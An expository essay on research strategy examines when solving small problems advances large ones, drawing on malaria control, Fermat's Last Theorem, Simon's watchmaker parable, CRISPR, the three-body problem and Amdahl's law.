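# When Solving Small Problems Helps Solve Large Ones, and How to Choose Them

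## What does the argument claim, and what does it leave open?

A large problem is a problem or risk that nobody yet knows how to solve fully, such as ending malaria or preventing war between states. People who work on such problems rarely try to solve them all at once. They pick something smaller, such as a blood test for one parasite or a treaty on one class of weapon, and hope that it helps solve the large problem. Researchers who study problem solving and research strategy ask when that hope is reasonable.

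A small problem is one that a single person or team can expect to solve, with a solution they would recognise. Small problems can still be hard. The scientists who published the genome of the deadliest malaria parasite in 2002 had worked on it for years. A small problem becomes a subproblem when someone takes it up because they think, perhaps wrongly, that it is part of a large problem or a step towards solving one. A local fix is a solution that removes one trouble where it appears and leaves the rest of the system as it was. An electrician who replaces a fuse every week without looking for the fault that blows it is making local fixes.

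### Two claims that can both be true

The claim is that solving some small problems helps solve large ones. The Wikipedia contributor Andrewa gives a simple version in *fix the little problem*, drawn from a career of repairing technology. When nobody understands a big problem but somebody understands a related little one, Andrewa would fix the little one first and see whether the big one disappears too. This is sensible advice for a computer system, where an engineer can make the repair and check the result the same afternoon, but checking may take decades for a disease or a war.

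The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth defends one form of the counterclaim that most local fixes do nothing for the large problem. This is compatible with the claim that some local fixes help, though people often argue as if one of the two had to be false. A single good example proves that some help, but we can't infer from it how many other small problems people solved at the same time, with the same hopes, to no effect. A long list of useless fixes can't refute the claim, since the next fix might be the exception.

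The counterclaim isn't true by definition either. A local fix doesn't change the rest of the system, but it can keep people alive until someone finds a cure, or lead a government to pay for the search.

So the real dispute is over how often small problems help, and whether anyone can pick out the useful ones beforehand. Some invented numbers show why the second matters as much as the first. Suppose a researcher has 100 small problems to choose from and 5 of them would help with the large one. If she picks blindly, her chance is 1 in 20. Now suppose she has a rough test of promise, which 4 of the 5 useful problems pass and 19 of the 95 useless ones pass as well. Picking among those 23, her chance is about 17%. If only 5 of the useless ones pass, it is 4 in 9. The base rate is the same throughout, and both claims are true throughout, yet "work on small problems" is poor advice in the first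 case and quite good advice in the last. (Blind picking can still pay if a success is worth more than twenty times what each attempt costs.)

A thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Beckstead, quoted in the EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions*, gives a reason to doubt that people have such a test. Someone in the year 1500 reads a novel with a telephone in it and decides to help future people talk over long distances. He knows almost nothing about telephones, so any design he drafts will be worthless. Beckstead thinks he would do better to become a teacher, or to fight political and religious threats to science. Toby Ord, another philosopher, replies that such comparisons with past centuries may mislead. He argues that most existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster, now comes from technologies developed since about the middle of the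 twentieth century, so people today can see which dangers to work on.

Neither man counts cases, and both compare targeted work with broad efforts such as education, which is a slightly different question. But their disagreement depends on how much is already known about the large problem. Beckstead's reader in 1500 had no relevant knowledge to work from. An inventor in 1870 who worked on sending sound down a wire knew much more, though his problem was just as narrow.

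### Six ways a small problem can bear on a large one

"Helps" can mean several things. One large problem is ending malaria, which *Plasmodium* parasites cause and *Anopheles* mosquitoes carry from person to person. A small problem can be related to it in at least six ways.

- It can be a part of the large problem. Health workers who want to clear malaria from a district have to find the people who carry the parasite, so a cheap and reliable blood test belongs to almost any full solution. On its own the test cures nobody.
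- It can be a simplified version. In Calcutta in 1898 Ronald Ross, a doctor in the Indian Medical Service, had few human cases that he could study, and turned to malaria in birds. He followed the parasite through the mosquito to its salivary glands and then infected healthy birds through mosquito bites. Before the year was out Giovanni Battista Grassi and his colleagues in Italy had shown the same route in humans. The mechanism carried over from birds to people. The kind of mosquito did not: Ross's birds caught the disease from *Culex*, and humans catch it from *Anopheles*.
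- It can be a proxy task, a measurable task that stands in for a goal that nobody can measure directly. No one can count the infections that a bed net prevented, so a programme counts the nets it hands out. The count is a good guide for as long as families hang the nets and sleep under them.
- It can be a source of tools. In 1939 Paul Müller, a chemist at the Swiss firm Geigy, found that DDT kills insects. He was looking for something to protect crops and fabrics. Malaria programmes later sprayed it on the walls of houses. This is spillover, the use of a result on a problem other than the one it was produced for.
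- It can be a stopgap that buys time. A treated net protects the people under it for about three years, by a short route that the EA Forum page breaks into distribution, installation and protection. The parasite survives elsewhere, and the danger returns when the net wears out.
- It can be a first success that wins support, close to what the psychologist Karl Weick called a small win. In the years after the Second World War, spraying campaigns cut malaria sharply in Italy and several other countries. Those results encouraged the World Health Assembly to adopt a programme of worldwide eradication in 1955. It retreated from that goal in 1969.

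One piece of work can stand in several of these relations at once. DDT was a borrowed tool, and the campaigns that used it were also the success that won support. The relations are still worth distinguishing, because an objection to one may not apply to another. A critic who proves that nets will never eradicate malaria has not shown that they are a bad stopgap, and the people who hand them out may never have claimed more. Similarly, a researcher can't defend work on bird malaria by pointing to the lives that nets save, because that is a defence of a different kind of work.

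### From Descartes to wicked problems

René Descartes advised dividing problems in his *Discourse on the Method* of 1637, and MacTutor's *Descartes' Method* reprints his four rules in translation. The first was to accept as true only what he clearly knew to be true. The second was to divide each difficulty into as many parts as possible, and as many as an adequate solution needed. The third was to start with the simplest objects and move step by step to the more complex. The fourth was to make his lists and reviews so complete that he could be sure he had left nothing out.

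Descartes's model was geometry, where long chains of easy steps lead to hard theorems, and he came to think that everything people can know is connected in the same way. If that is right, it is safe to work on small results, because each is a link that stays sound once someone has proved it. The fourth rule is to check that no link is missing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes’ Method* reports that his unfinished *Rules* defines a method as a set of reliable, easy rules that would, among other things, keep the person who follows them from wasting mental effort.

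Leibniz compared Descartes's rules to a chemist's instructions to take what you need, do as you should and get the result you want. This criticism applies most to the second rule, since Descartes did not say where to divide a problem. Descartes did admit in a letter of 1638 that the *Discourse* did not properly express his method.

Where to divide a problem matters a great deal when its parts depend on one another. *Dealing with complexity* (2015), a paper on how organisations search for solutions, considers a manager who has to change what a firm does after a shock from outside. A change at one stage of production may affect the other stages, so the manager cannot optimise each one separately. To use invented figures, suppose a factory earns 5 with its old machines and old suppliers, 3 with new machines alone, 4 with new suppliers alone, and 9 with both. A manager who changes one thing at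 a time and keeps only the improvements will stay at 5. This problem does not arise in geometry, because proving one lemma never makes another false.

Three centuries after Descartes, Karl Popper argued for small steps without assuming that the world resembles geometry. He made the argument in a 1940 lecture, "Ideal and reality in society", which the software blogger leontrolski (2022) reproduces in *Karl Popper on rewrites*. Popper opposes the Utopian engineer, who wants a blueprint of the ideal society before anyone acts. He favours the piecemeal engineer, who looks for the greatest and most urgent evils and tackles them through single institutions, such as health insurance or arbitration courts. If such a reform goes wrong, the damage is limited and people can put it right.

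Popper's main argument is about learning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he wanted reformers to alter one institution at a time because, when many change together, nobody can tell which cause had which effect. In the lecture, he answered the objection that mechanical engineers design whole factories on paper. They can do so, he said, because they have already made all kinds of mistakes, and a new machine contains many small improvements to older ones. By this argument, large plans work only within the range of experience that piecemeal work has already supplied.

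This is a strong argument for small steps, but it does not fully support the claim. Popper also argued against the Utopians that when an ideal is very distant, it is hard to say whether a given step led towards it or away from it. The same difficulty faces a researcher who picks a subproblem for the sake of a large problem whose solution is decades away. Popper could avoid it because he judged a reform by the suffering it relieved now, so a reform was worth having even if it led to nothing further. The researcher cannot do the same if the subproblem has no value of its own.

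It is also not always obvious which steps are small. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when Popper wrote his main political books, he counted at least the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal planning.

Small steps can also create new problems. An essay on the economics site Econlib, following the economists Amy Finkelstein and Liran Einav, gives the example of American health care, where legislators passed a policy to deal with a problem, the policy caused new problems, and they passed further policies to deal with those. The essay contrasts this with the Porsche 911, which engineers have refined in small steps for decades, and suggests that piecemeal work succeeds where the engineer understands the system, gets quick and accurate feedback, and has a reason to act on it. These conditions seem plausible to me, though two examples cannot establish them. The health care case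 does not show that starting afresh would have gone better, and the essayist is unconvinced by Finkelstein and Einav's plan for doing so.

The American political scientist Charles Lindblom (1959), in *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, started from the limits of the decision-maker. He imagined an administrator setting policy on inflation. The administrator could list every value at stake, from full employment to the protection of small savings, and work out how much of each is worth how much of the others. He would then compare every possible policy, including the abolition of all prices and the removal of all controls, and pick the best. Alternatively, he could aim at level prices, consider one or two other goals and ignore the rest for now. The University of Utah's *Muddling Through* compares the two methods under Lindblom's names, root and branch. With the root method, the administrator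 settles values before analysing policies. With the branch method, he does both together through a series of limited comparisons.

*Incrementalism* (2015), a review of Lindblom's work more than half a century later, finds that his criticism of comprehensive planning, the "root method", has held up well. It reports that his own method has almost disappeared as a complete strategy, but that its separate rules of thumb thrive in many applied fields, often alongside the optimising he had set them against. This gives good reason to think that people cannot solve large policy problems whole, but it does not show that a series of small changes will solve them.

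Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber argued the opposing view in "Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning" (1973). They called social policy problems "wicked", meaning resistant to solution, and contrasted them with the "tame" problems of mathematics, chess and puzzles. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation and no point at which the work is finished. Its solutions can be better or worse but not true or false, and no test of them is final. Each wicked problem can be seen as a symptom of another.

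If Rittel and Webber are right, the first difficulty is the definition of a small problem, which requires a solution that people would recognise. A planner can separate such a problem from a wicked one only by choosing one explanation of what is wrong, and somebody with a different explanation will say that the planner has treated a symptom. Popper recommended small reforms because people can learn from their mistakes, but Rittel and Webber held that every attempt on a wicked problem is a "one-shot operation", which changes the situation and leaves no chance to learn by trial and error.

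Taken literally, that claim is too strong, since governments do revise taxes and insurance schemes in light of results. It is more convincing for a motorway or a housing estate, which people must live with for decades. Rittel and Webber were also writing about social policy, so their argument does not apply to every large problem. With malaria, for example, whether a drug kills the parasite is a tame question that researchers can settle in a laboratory, but how to persuade a poor country's government to keep paying for nets after deaths have fallen is much closer to a wicked one.

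## How can solving a small problem help solve a large one?

A small problem can bring the solution of a large one closer as a part of it, as a simplified version or as a source of tools, but each of these works only under certain conditions. It can also help by revealing that a plan somebody was counting on cannot work. (A success can also keep people working and bring them allies, but that has more to do with the people than with the problem.)

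### Decomposition and the two watchmakers

The social scientist Herbert Simon gave the best-known account of how parts add up to a whole in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who made watches of about 1,000 parts each and were often interrupted by customers' phone calls. When Tempus put down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it fell to pieces and he had to start again, and he ended up losing his shop. Hora built assemblies of ten parts, joined ten of those into a larger assembly, and joined ten of the larger ones into a watch. His business prospered because he lost only the assembly he was holding when the phone rang.

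Suppose the chance of a call is 1% each time either man adds a part. Tempus finishes a watch only if he adds 1,000 parts in a row undisturbed, and the chance of that is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 43 in a million (Simon printed 44). Hora needs to add only ten parts in a row undisturbed, and he succeeds in about 90% of his attempts. For each watch, he has to complete 100 small assemblies, ten larger ones and the watch itself, which makes 111 successes in all.

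Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora, roughly twice the true figure. He counted five parts for each of Hora's attempts, about the number Hora loses when the phone rings, but most of Hora's attempts reach the full ten. If the chance of a call is *p* per part, a watchmaker who needs to add *n* parts in a row without interruption will handle ((1 − *p*)<sup>−*n*</sup> − 1)/*p* parts on average to do it. This formula gives the following totals.

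| Chance of a call at each part | Parts Tempus handles per watch | Parts Hora handles per watch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,110 |
| 0.1% | about 1,720 | about 1,116 |
| 1% | about 2.3 million | about 1,174 |

With no calls, Hora is slower than Tempus, because he has to fit his assemblies together as well as build them. With one call per thousand parts, he is about one and a half times as fast as Tempus, and with one per hundred, he is about 2,000 times as fast. So the benefit of dividing a problem depends heavily on how often the work is interrupted. Research is interrupted often, because grants end, people change jobs, and arguments that looked sound turn out to be flawed. Dividing a job helps much less when one team can finish it in a month.

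Hora's method also works only because his assemblies hold together when he puts them down. The equivalent in research is a result that other people can use years later without the rest of the project. The genome of the malaria parasite, for example, would have stayed useful even if everyone who sequenced it had stopped working in biology. Half of a proof usually can't be used this way, because nobody knows what the missing half will require.

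Simon applied the parable to problem solving, where any partial result that people can recognise as progress plays the role of the stable assembly. His example is a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A burglar who tries combinations blindly will need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the lock is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, he can set the dials one by one and will need only about 500.

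The burglar needs both the click and dials whose correct settings don't depend on one another. The factory in the previous section doesn't meet the second condition. Installing new machines alone cuts its earnings, which suggests to the manager that he has made a mistake, even though he has put half of the best solution in place.

Few real problems have parts as independent as the dials. Simon's nearly decomposable system is more realistic. Its parts affect one another, but much more weakly than the pieces inside each part affect one another. He describes a building with perfect insulation on the outside, good insulation between the rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. At first every cubicle has a different temperature. After several hours the temperatures within each room are almost even, though one room may still be much warmer than the next. After several days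 the temperature is nearly the same throughout the building.

Simon and the economist Albert Ando had worked out that, over a short period, each part of such a system behaves almost as if the others did not exist. Over a long period the other parts matter, but only through some total or average. For example, someone who wants to predict a room's temperature next week needs one thermometer for each neighbouring room rather than one for each cubicle.

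Mosquitoes rarely fly more than a few kilometres, so a team can clear malaria from a single district in a few seasons while paying little attention to neighbouring districts. In later years travellers bring the parasite back, and the outcome then depends on how much malaria there is in the surrounding country, but hardly at all on which villages have it. Clearing the district helps solve the larger problem as long as somebody deals with malaria elsewhere before the parasite returns.

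Simon admitted that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny fraction of all imaginable systems, but he thought they were common in nature and society. In one of his examples, an economy, the price of a commodity depends mostly on the prices and quantities of a few others, but household consumption is strongly linked to most other parts of the economy. Anyone who divides an economy into parts to study it therefore has to treat consumption separately. A large problem may well contain a similarly connected part, and a researcher who doesn't know about it will divide the problem in a way that ignores those connections.

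The parable is least like research here, because Hora had designed the watch and knew how to divide it into parts. A researcher has to guess how to divide an unsolved problem, and may finish a part that the eventual solution doesn't need.

A problem can also have too many parts to solve one by one. Fermat's Last Theorem, stated by Pierre de Fermat around 1637, says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a<sup>n</sup>* + *b<sup>n</sup>* = *c<sup>n</sup>* when *n* is greater than 2. It divides neatly into cases for 4 and each odd prime, because every such *n* is a multiple of one of these, and a solution for *n* would also give a solution for that factor. Fermat proved the case for 4, Leonhard Euler for 3, Dirichlet and Legendre for 5, and Gabriel Lamé for 7. These results were permanent and did not depend on one another. By 1993, with the help of computers, mathematicians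 had settled every exponent up to four million. But there are infinitely many primes, so this approach was no nearer to proving the theorem than it had been after the first few cases.

### Auxiliary problems

In *How to Solve It* (1945), the mathematician George Polya advised anyone who cannot solve a problem to try a related one first, perhaps one that is more specific or more accessible. He called this an auxiliary problem, one that people consider only because they hope it will help with another. He compared someone who never looks for an auxiliary problem to an insect that keeps flying at a closed window when the window beside it is open.

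Polya distinguished two ways an auxiliary problem can help. The first is by providing a result that can be used in the original problem. For example, substituting *y* for *x*² turns *x*⁴ − 13*x*² + 36 = 0 into *y*² − 13*y* + 36 = 0, a quadratic that school methods can solve. Its solutions are *y* = 4 and *y* = 9, so *x* is 2, −2, 3 or −3. Here the two problems are equivalent, since a solution of either gives a solution of the other.

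Solving a small problem can also provide a method for solving the large one. Suppose someone wants the diagonal of a box with edges of 3, 4 and 12, and can't see how to find it. An easier problem is to find the diagonal of the 3-by-4 base, which is 5 by Pythagoras's theorem. That diagonal and the box's upright edge are the shorter sides of a second right-angled triangle, so applying the same theorem to 5 and 12 gives the diagonal of the box, 13.

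In Polya's terms, the rectangle is a less ambitious problem than the box. Setting the height to zero in the box's formula gives the rectangle's formula, but getting from the rectangle to the box takes an extra idea, in this case the second triangle. Whoever works on the easier problem takes the risk that the extra idea won't turn up. Ronald Ross took this risk when he studied malaria in birds, and Grassi and his colleagues supplied the missing step when they found that *Anopheles* mosquitoes carry the human disease.

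Polya acknowledged that working on an auxiliary problem takes time away from the original, and he knew of no infallible method for finding a good one. In a chain of reductions, a mathematician may also lose solutions by replacing a problem with a narrower one, then pick up false ones by replacing that with a wider one. After a few such steps, her problem may have nothing to do with the original, so Polya told his readers to check at each step whether the new condition is equivalent to the old.

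In *Mathematical Problems*, his 1900 lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians in Paris, David Hilbert suggested that when mathematicians fail to solve a problem, perhaps in most cases it is because they have not fully solved some easier ones. He concluded that everything depends on finding those easier problems and solving them with concepts that generalise. The last condition matters most here, because a trick that works for only one special case does not help with the general problem. The work on Fermat's Last Theorem one exponent at a time included several such tricks.

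Hilbert and Polya both wrote from experience and didn't count cases. Price, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *A Detailed Characterization of the Expert Problem-Solving Process in Science and Engineering*, note that accounts such as Polya's rest on little empirical evidence, and that students taught step-by-step strategies have often learned to follow the steps without getting much better at solving problems. They interviewed 52 scientists and engineers about their own work and found that experts relied heavily on predictive models from their fields. This fits a gap in Polya's advice to "find an easier related problem". The advice is sensible, but someone who doesn't already know the field well will have trouble telling which easier problems are related in the way that matters.

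### How the semistable case was enough for Fermat

The eventual proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contains a simpler version that worked, though mathematicians reached it through a problem that looked harder.

That harder problem concerned elliptic curves, which are the graphs of certain cubic equations in two variables, such as *y*² = *x*³ − *x*. For each prime number, one can count the equation's solutions when only remainders after division by that prime matter. A curve is modular if these counts match, prime by prime, the coefficients of a modular form, which is a highly symmetric function. In the 1950s and 1960s, Yutaka Taniyama and Goro Shimura developed a conjecture, with no obvious connection to Fermat's Last Theorem, that every elliptic curve with rational coefficients is modular.

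Andrew Wiles (1995), in *Modular elliptic curves and Fermat's Last Theorem*, describes how the connection came about. In 1985 Gerhard Frey considered what would happen if Fermat were wrong and *a<sup>p</sup>* + *b<sup>p</sup>* = *c<sup>p</sup>* for some prime *p*. One could then write down the elliptic curve *y*² = *x*(*x* − *a<sup>p</sup>*)(*x* + *b<sup>p</sup>*). Frey thought this curve would be too strange to be modular, so the conjecture would rule out both the curve and the solution to Fermat's equation. Jean-Pierre Serre formulated precisely what was missing from this argument, and Kenneth Ribet proved it in the summer of 1986. If Frey's curve were modular, a modular form of a particular, very simple type would have to exist, and a short check confirms that none does.

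From then on, a proof that all elliptic curves are modular would also have proved Fermat's Last Theorem. In Polya's terms, this conjecture was the more ambitious problem, because it implies Fermat's Last Theorem but is not implied by it. Polya observed that the more ambitious problem is sometimes the more accessible one, which he called the inventor's paradox. The conjecture was more accessible because number theorists had been developing methods for elliptic curves and modular forms for decades.

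They did not need the whole conjecture either. According to lecture notes from MIT, Frey's curve is semistable, which means that no prime divides its conductor (a number attached to the curve) more than once, so they only had to show that semistable curves are modular. Wiles started on the problem as soon as he heard of Ribet's result.

Wiles also looked for easier cases within this one. Each elliptic curve has a packet of symmetry data for every prime, and he hoped at first that the packet for 2 would be manageable. After several months he switched to 3, because a theorem by Robert Langlands and Jerrold Tunnell already implied that the packet for 3 was modular. He could then try to extend that result to 9, 27 and all the higher powers of 3. The argument at 3 fails for some semistable curves. For each of these he used the prime 5 instead, finding a second curve that had the same packet for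 5 and that he had already proved modular.

Wiles announced his proof in June 1993. Reviewers found a gap, which he closed in September 1994 with Richard Taylor's help, and the proof appeared in 1995. Solving the semistable case helped in both of the ways Polya describes, since its result was enough to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and its method carried over to the remaining curves. Darmon (2007), in *A Proof of the Full Shimura-Taniyama-Weil Conjecture Is Announced*, reports that Christophe Breuil, Brian Conrad, Fred Diamond and Taylor had a proof for all elliptic curves six years after Wiles's announcement.

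The semistable case is weak evidence that solving small problems helps solve large ones. It was small only in comparison with the full conjecture, and nobody in 1986 could have expected to finish it, so it hardly counts as a small problem. The contributions of Frey and Ribet are better evidence. Each was a limited piece of work with a result that other mathematicians could check, and together they turned a problem that nobody knew how to attack into one with a known route, however long. Wiles had good reason to work on the semistable case for seven years because Ribet had already proved that it would be enough to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Most researchers who choose a special case don't know in advance that solving it will solve the larger problem.

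### Why two bodies are not enough for three

In astronomy, the solution to a simple problem did not carry over to a harder one. Isaac Newton worked out exactly how two bodies move when the only force is the gravity between them, but there is no comparable solution for three bodies.

The two-body problem is easy because it can be reduced to the problem of one body moving around a fixed point. The two bodies' common centre of mass moves in a straight line at constant speed, so an astronomer can subtract that motion and track only the position of one body relative to the other. Energy and angular momentum stay constant, which is enough to determine the shape of the orbit: an ellipse, a parabola or a hyperbola.

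With three bodies, subtracting the motion of the centre of mass leaves two arrows. Each body's path changes the pull on the other two, which changes their paths, which changes the pull on the first. The constant quantities are too few to determine the result. Around 1890 Henri Poincaré found that three bodies can move in ways so tangled that a tiny difference in where they start leads to a completely different future. (In 1912 Karl Sundman did find a general solution in the form of an infinite series, but it converges so slowly that nobody can compute with it.)

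Going from three bodies to two removes the feedback that makes the three-body problem hard, so someone who studied only pairs of bodies would never encounter it. By contrast, the restriction to semistable curves excluded many cases but kept Frey's curve, which was the one that mattered.

*How To Choose A Subproblem* gives a rule for telling these cases apart when using toy models, which are deliberately simplified versions of a system built to study one feature of it. The rule is to find the simplest system that still has the thing the researcher cares about. The essay is by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical work on keeping AI systems to the goals people intend. The researcher used to study how liquids turn into glass. Window glass contains silicon, oxygen and various impurities, but an imaginary glass with one kind of atom still goes through the transition,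 so the researcher studied that instead.

The rule is hard to apply because a researcher often learns which feature matters only by solving the large problem. Before Poincaré, an astronomer could reasonably have thought that the three-body problem was just the two-body problem with more algebra, and for many purposes it is. The Sun is about a thousand times as heavy as Jupiter, so each planet moves almost as if it and the Sun were alone, and astronomers can add the pull of the other planets as small corrections. The solar system is nearly decomposable in Simon's sense, at least over periods that matter to people. The two-body solution is therefore a good start for predicting where Mars will be next year, but it is nearly useless for three stars of similar mass that pass near one another.

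### Tools from unrelated work

A small result can also help with a large problem that it doesn't resemble. The gene-editing method CRISPR started with an oddity in bacterial DNA. In 1987, while sequencing a gene of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, Yoshizumi Ishino and his colleagues at Osaka University found a short stretch of DNA next to the gene that repeated several times, with unrelated sequences between the copies. They reported that they did not know what it was for. A few years later Francisco Mojica, a doctoral student in Alicante, found similar repeats in a microbe from the local salt ponds, and he went on to study them for more than a decade.

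In 2005 three research groups, including Mojica's, reported that many of the sequences between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. Mojica suggested that the repeats were part of an immune system. Two years later Rodolphe Barrangou, Philippe Horvath and colleagues at the food company Danisco tested this idea on a bacterium used to make yoghurt. They exposed it to viruses and found that the survivors had inserted pieces of viral DNA between their repeats. When the researchers removed those pieces, the bacteria lost their resistance.

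Over the following years several groups worked out the mechanism. The bacterium copies a stored piece of viral DNA into RNA, and the RNA attaches to a protein, which cuts any DNA that matches the RNA. In 2012 Emmanuelle Charpentier, Jennifer Doudna and their colleagues showed that they could design the RNA themselves and make one such protein, Cas9, cut DNA where they chose. A group in Vilnius under Virginijus Siksnys reached similar results independently. By early 2013 other laboratories had used the method to edit human cells, and in 2023 British regulators approved the first treatment based on it, for two inherited blood disorders.

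To spread like this, a tool has to work outside the place where people found it. Cas9 needs little besides a piece of RNA, and it cuts DNA in a test tube or a human cell as well as in a bacterium. People also have to want the tool. Biologists could already edit genes in 2012, but they had to engineer a new protein for each target. With Cas9, they only had to change about twenty letters of RNA, and biologists in thousands of laboratories knew at once how they would use it.

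Malaria researchers have also used CRISPR. In 2018 Andrea Crisanti's group at Imperial College London used it to spread a gene that made females sterile through caged populations of *Anopheles* mosquitoes, and the populations died out. We don't yet know whether this can be done safely in the wild, but the researchers who sequenced *E. coli* DNA in 1987 could not have given mosquito control as a reason for their work.

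It is therefore hard to justify working on any particular small problem by the tools it might produce. In 1987, the repeats behind CRISPR were one oddity among a great many, and most of the others have not changed medicine, even though each step towards CRISPR seems in hindsight to lead to the next. The people who worked on the repeats had other reasons for doing so. Danisco, for instance, wanted to stop viruses from ruining its yoghurt cultures, and would have benefited from the work even if it had never led to gene editing.

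Hilbert held that people who look for methods without a definite problem in mind mostly look in vain. He gave the example of Ernst Kummer's work on Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians had tried to prove the theorem in enlarged number systems, where factorisation into primes is not always unique. Among the whole numbers, 6 splits into primes only as 2 × 3. Once √−5 is allowed, it also equals (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these four factors splits any further. Kummer invented ideal numbers, which restore unique factorisation in the systems he needed. He used them to prove the theorem for a large class of prime exponents, including every odd prime below 100 except 37, 59 and 67. The general theorem remained unproved, but in 1900 Hilbert said that a generalisation of Kummer's law of unique factorisation stood at the centre of number theory.

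The historian Harold Edwards later argued that Fermat's Last Theorem was not Kummer's main interest, and that Kummer developed ideal numbers mostly to study higher reciprocity laws. If so, Hilbert named the wrong problem, but he was still right that a specific problem led Kummer to ideal numbers. The development of CRISPR also fits Hilbert's remark. At each stage, researchers were trying to explain a particular sequence or protect a particular bacterium, and hardly any of them were looking for a general method of editing genes.

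### Ruling out an approach

Sometimes the useful outcome of a small problem is that something doesn't work. In 1769 Euler proposed a claim that would have included Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes as its simplest case. He thought that it always takes at least three cubes to add up to a cube, at least four fourth powers to add up to a fourth power, at least five fifth powers to add up to a fifth power, and so on. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin searched by computer and found that

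27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

Four positive fifth powers can add up to another fifth power: 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. Euler had claimed that at least five were needed, as part of a general claim that it takes at least n positive nth powers to add up to another nth power. Anyone can check the equation in a few minutes, and this one case shows that the general claim is false, so no attempt to prove it can succeed.

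A single counterexample can refute a claim about all cases. Few research plans depend on such a claim, but Lamé's attempted proof of Fermat's Last Theorem did. He announced it to the Paris Academy of Sciences in March 1847. His argument split *x<sup>p</sup>* + *y<sup>p</sup>* into *p* factors in an enlarged number system and assumed that numbers there break into primes in only one way. Joseph Liouville questioned that assumption at the meeting. In May Kummer wrote that three years earlier he had published a proof that it was false. The first exponent for which it fails is 23, and that one failure was enough to invalidate Lamé's proof.

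But Kummer's ideal numbers repaired the argument for the many exponents where the failure was limited. Before abandoning a plan over a failed test, a researcher needs to know whether the plan depends on what failed. *How To Choose A Subproblem* argues that people who advise young researchers are too quick to assume that it does, and that a promising approach deserves an attempt at repair.

The same essayist is all in favour of checks that cost almost nothing. The essay's running example is an algorithm for analysing neural networks that depends on certain statistics growing no faster than in proportion to a size parameter. Before anyone spends months adapting it to transformers, the type of network behind current language models, they can find out whether that is still true. The essayist puts this at about ten minutes' work. In most cases such a check only confirms what the researcher already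 believed, but now and then it would have saved a month. (Which check to run first, when there are several, depends on their costs and on how likely each is to fail.)

Researchers usually learn less when an approach passes a test than when it fails. Suppose an approach has a 20% chance of being sound, and every sound approach passes the test. If the approach fails, it is unsound. If it passes, the chance that it is sound depends on how often unsound approaches pass too. If half of them do, the chance rises from 20% to 33%. If nine in ten do, it rises only to about 22%. A small problem that nearly any approach could solve is therefore a poor test of a particular approach.

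In rare cases, people manage to rule out every approach at once. Hilbert pointed to problems such as squaring the circle and solving every fifth-degree equation by taking roots, which stayed open for centuries until somebody proved that they had no solution of the kind people were looking for. He thought perpetual motion was a similar case in physics. A single failed machine might only have been badly built, but after many failures investigators asked how the forces of nature must be related if no machine can run for ever. That question led them to the law of conservation of energy.

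## Why might most local fixes do nothing for the large problem?

A researcher can solve a small problem correctly without making any progress on the large one. Whether the solution helps often depends far more on how the parts of the large problem combine, and on whether the solution fits with parts that nobody has solved yet, than on the quality of the work.

### When one part limits the whole

Suppose a computer program takes 100 minutes to run, and one part of it takes 10 of those minutes. Doubling the speed of that part cuts the total to 95 minutes. Even if the part became instantaneous, the program would still take 90 minutes, so work on that part can't make the program more than about 11% faster.

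In general, when a part takes a fraction *f* of the total time and someone makes it *s* times as fast, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

times as fast. Here 1 − *f* is the time that everything else takes, and *f*/*s* is the time that the improved part now takes. As *s* grows, *f*/*s* shrinks towards zero, and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − *f*). In an example from Saylor Academy, which publishes free online courses, many processors can share 95% of a program's work, so the limit is 20 times the original speed.

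Engineers call this Amdahl's law, although Gene Amdahl of IBM made the argument in words and left the formula to others. Some of his colleagues wanted to build faster computers by joining many processors. Amdahl replied in *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* (1967) that about 40% of the instructions in ordinary use were housekeeping, such as moving data around, and that this work apparently had to happen one step after another. He thought a single-purpose machine might halve that share, to 20%, but that nobody was likely to cut it to a third of its size. If 20% of the work stays sequential, the limit is five times the speed of one processor, and Amdahl put it at five to seven. He concluded that effort spent on parallel processing was wasted unless sequential processing improved at nearly the same rate.

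John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people who get a bigger computer usually give it a bigger job. If a machine with 100 processors spends 5% of its time on sequential work, a single processor would need about 95 times as long for the same job. If the sequential work instead takes 5% of the single processor's time, Amdahl's formula gives a speed-up of only about 17. Both calculations are correct, but they describe different jobs. Gustafson's is more useful when people take on more work as their tools improve, as when biologists with faster sequencing machines sequence more genomes. A goal such as ending malaria stays the same size as tools improve, so Amdahl's is usually closer.

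The bottleneck, the part that limits progress on the whole, can also change. If a colleague cuts the rest of the 100-minute program from 90 minutes to 9, the 10-minute part will take more than half of the total, and making it instantaneous would more than double the program's speed. A fix that hardly matters today may therefore matter a great deal once someone has solved the current bottleneck.

Amdahl also said of bottlenecks, "If it were easy they would not have been left as bottlenecks," which applies well beyond computing. People solve the easy parts first, so what still holds up the whole is usually something that others have failed to solve or have avoided. Someone who picks a small problem because it looks solvable is therefore less likely to have picked the bottleneck.

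Chances of success work similarly. If a project has three parts that must all succeed, with independent chances of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05, the project's chance of success is their product, 4.05%.

| What the team does | Chance that the project succeeds |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 4.05% |
| Makes the first part certain | 4.5% |
| Makes the first and second parts certain | 5% |
| Raises the third part from 0.05 to 0.15 | 12.15% |

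Making the first part certain raises the project's chance of success by 0.45 percentage points, while raising the third from 5% to 15% adds 8.1 points, 18 times as much. The third part may well be harder to improve, but the team should still prefer it unless the work takes more than 18 times the resources. Raising the third part to just 5.6% or so would help as much as making the first certain.

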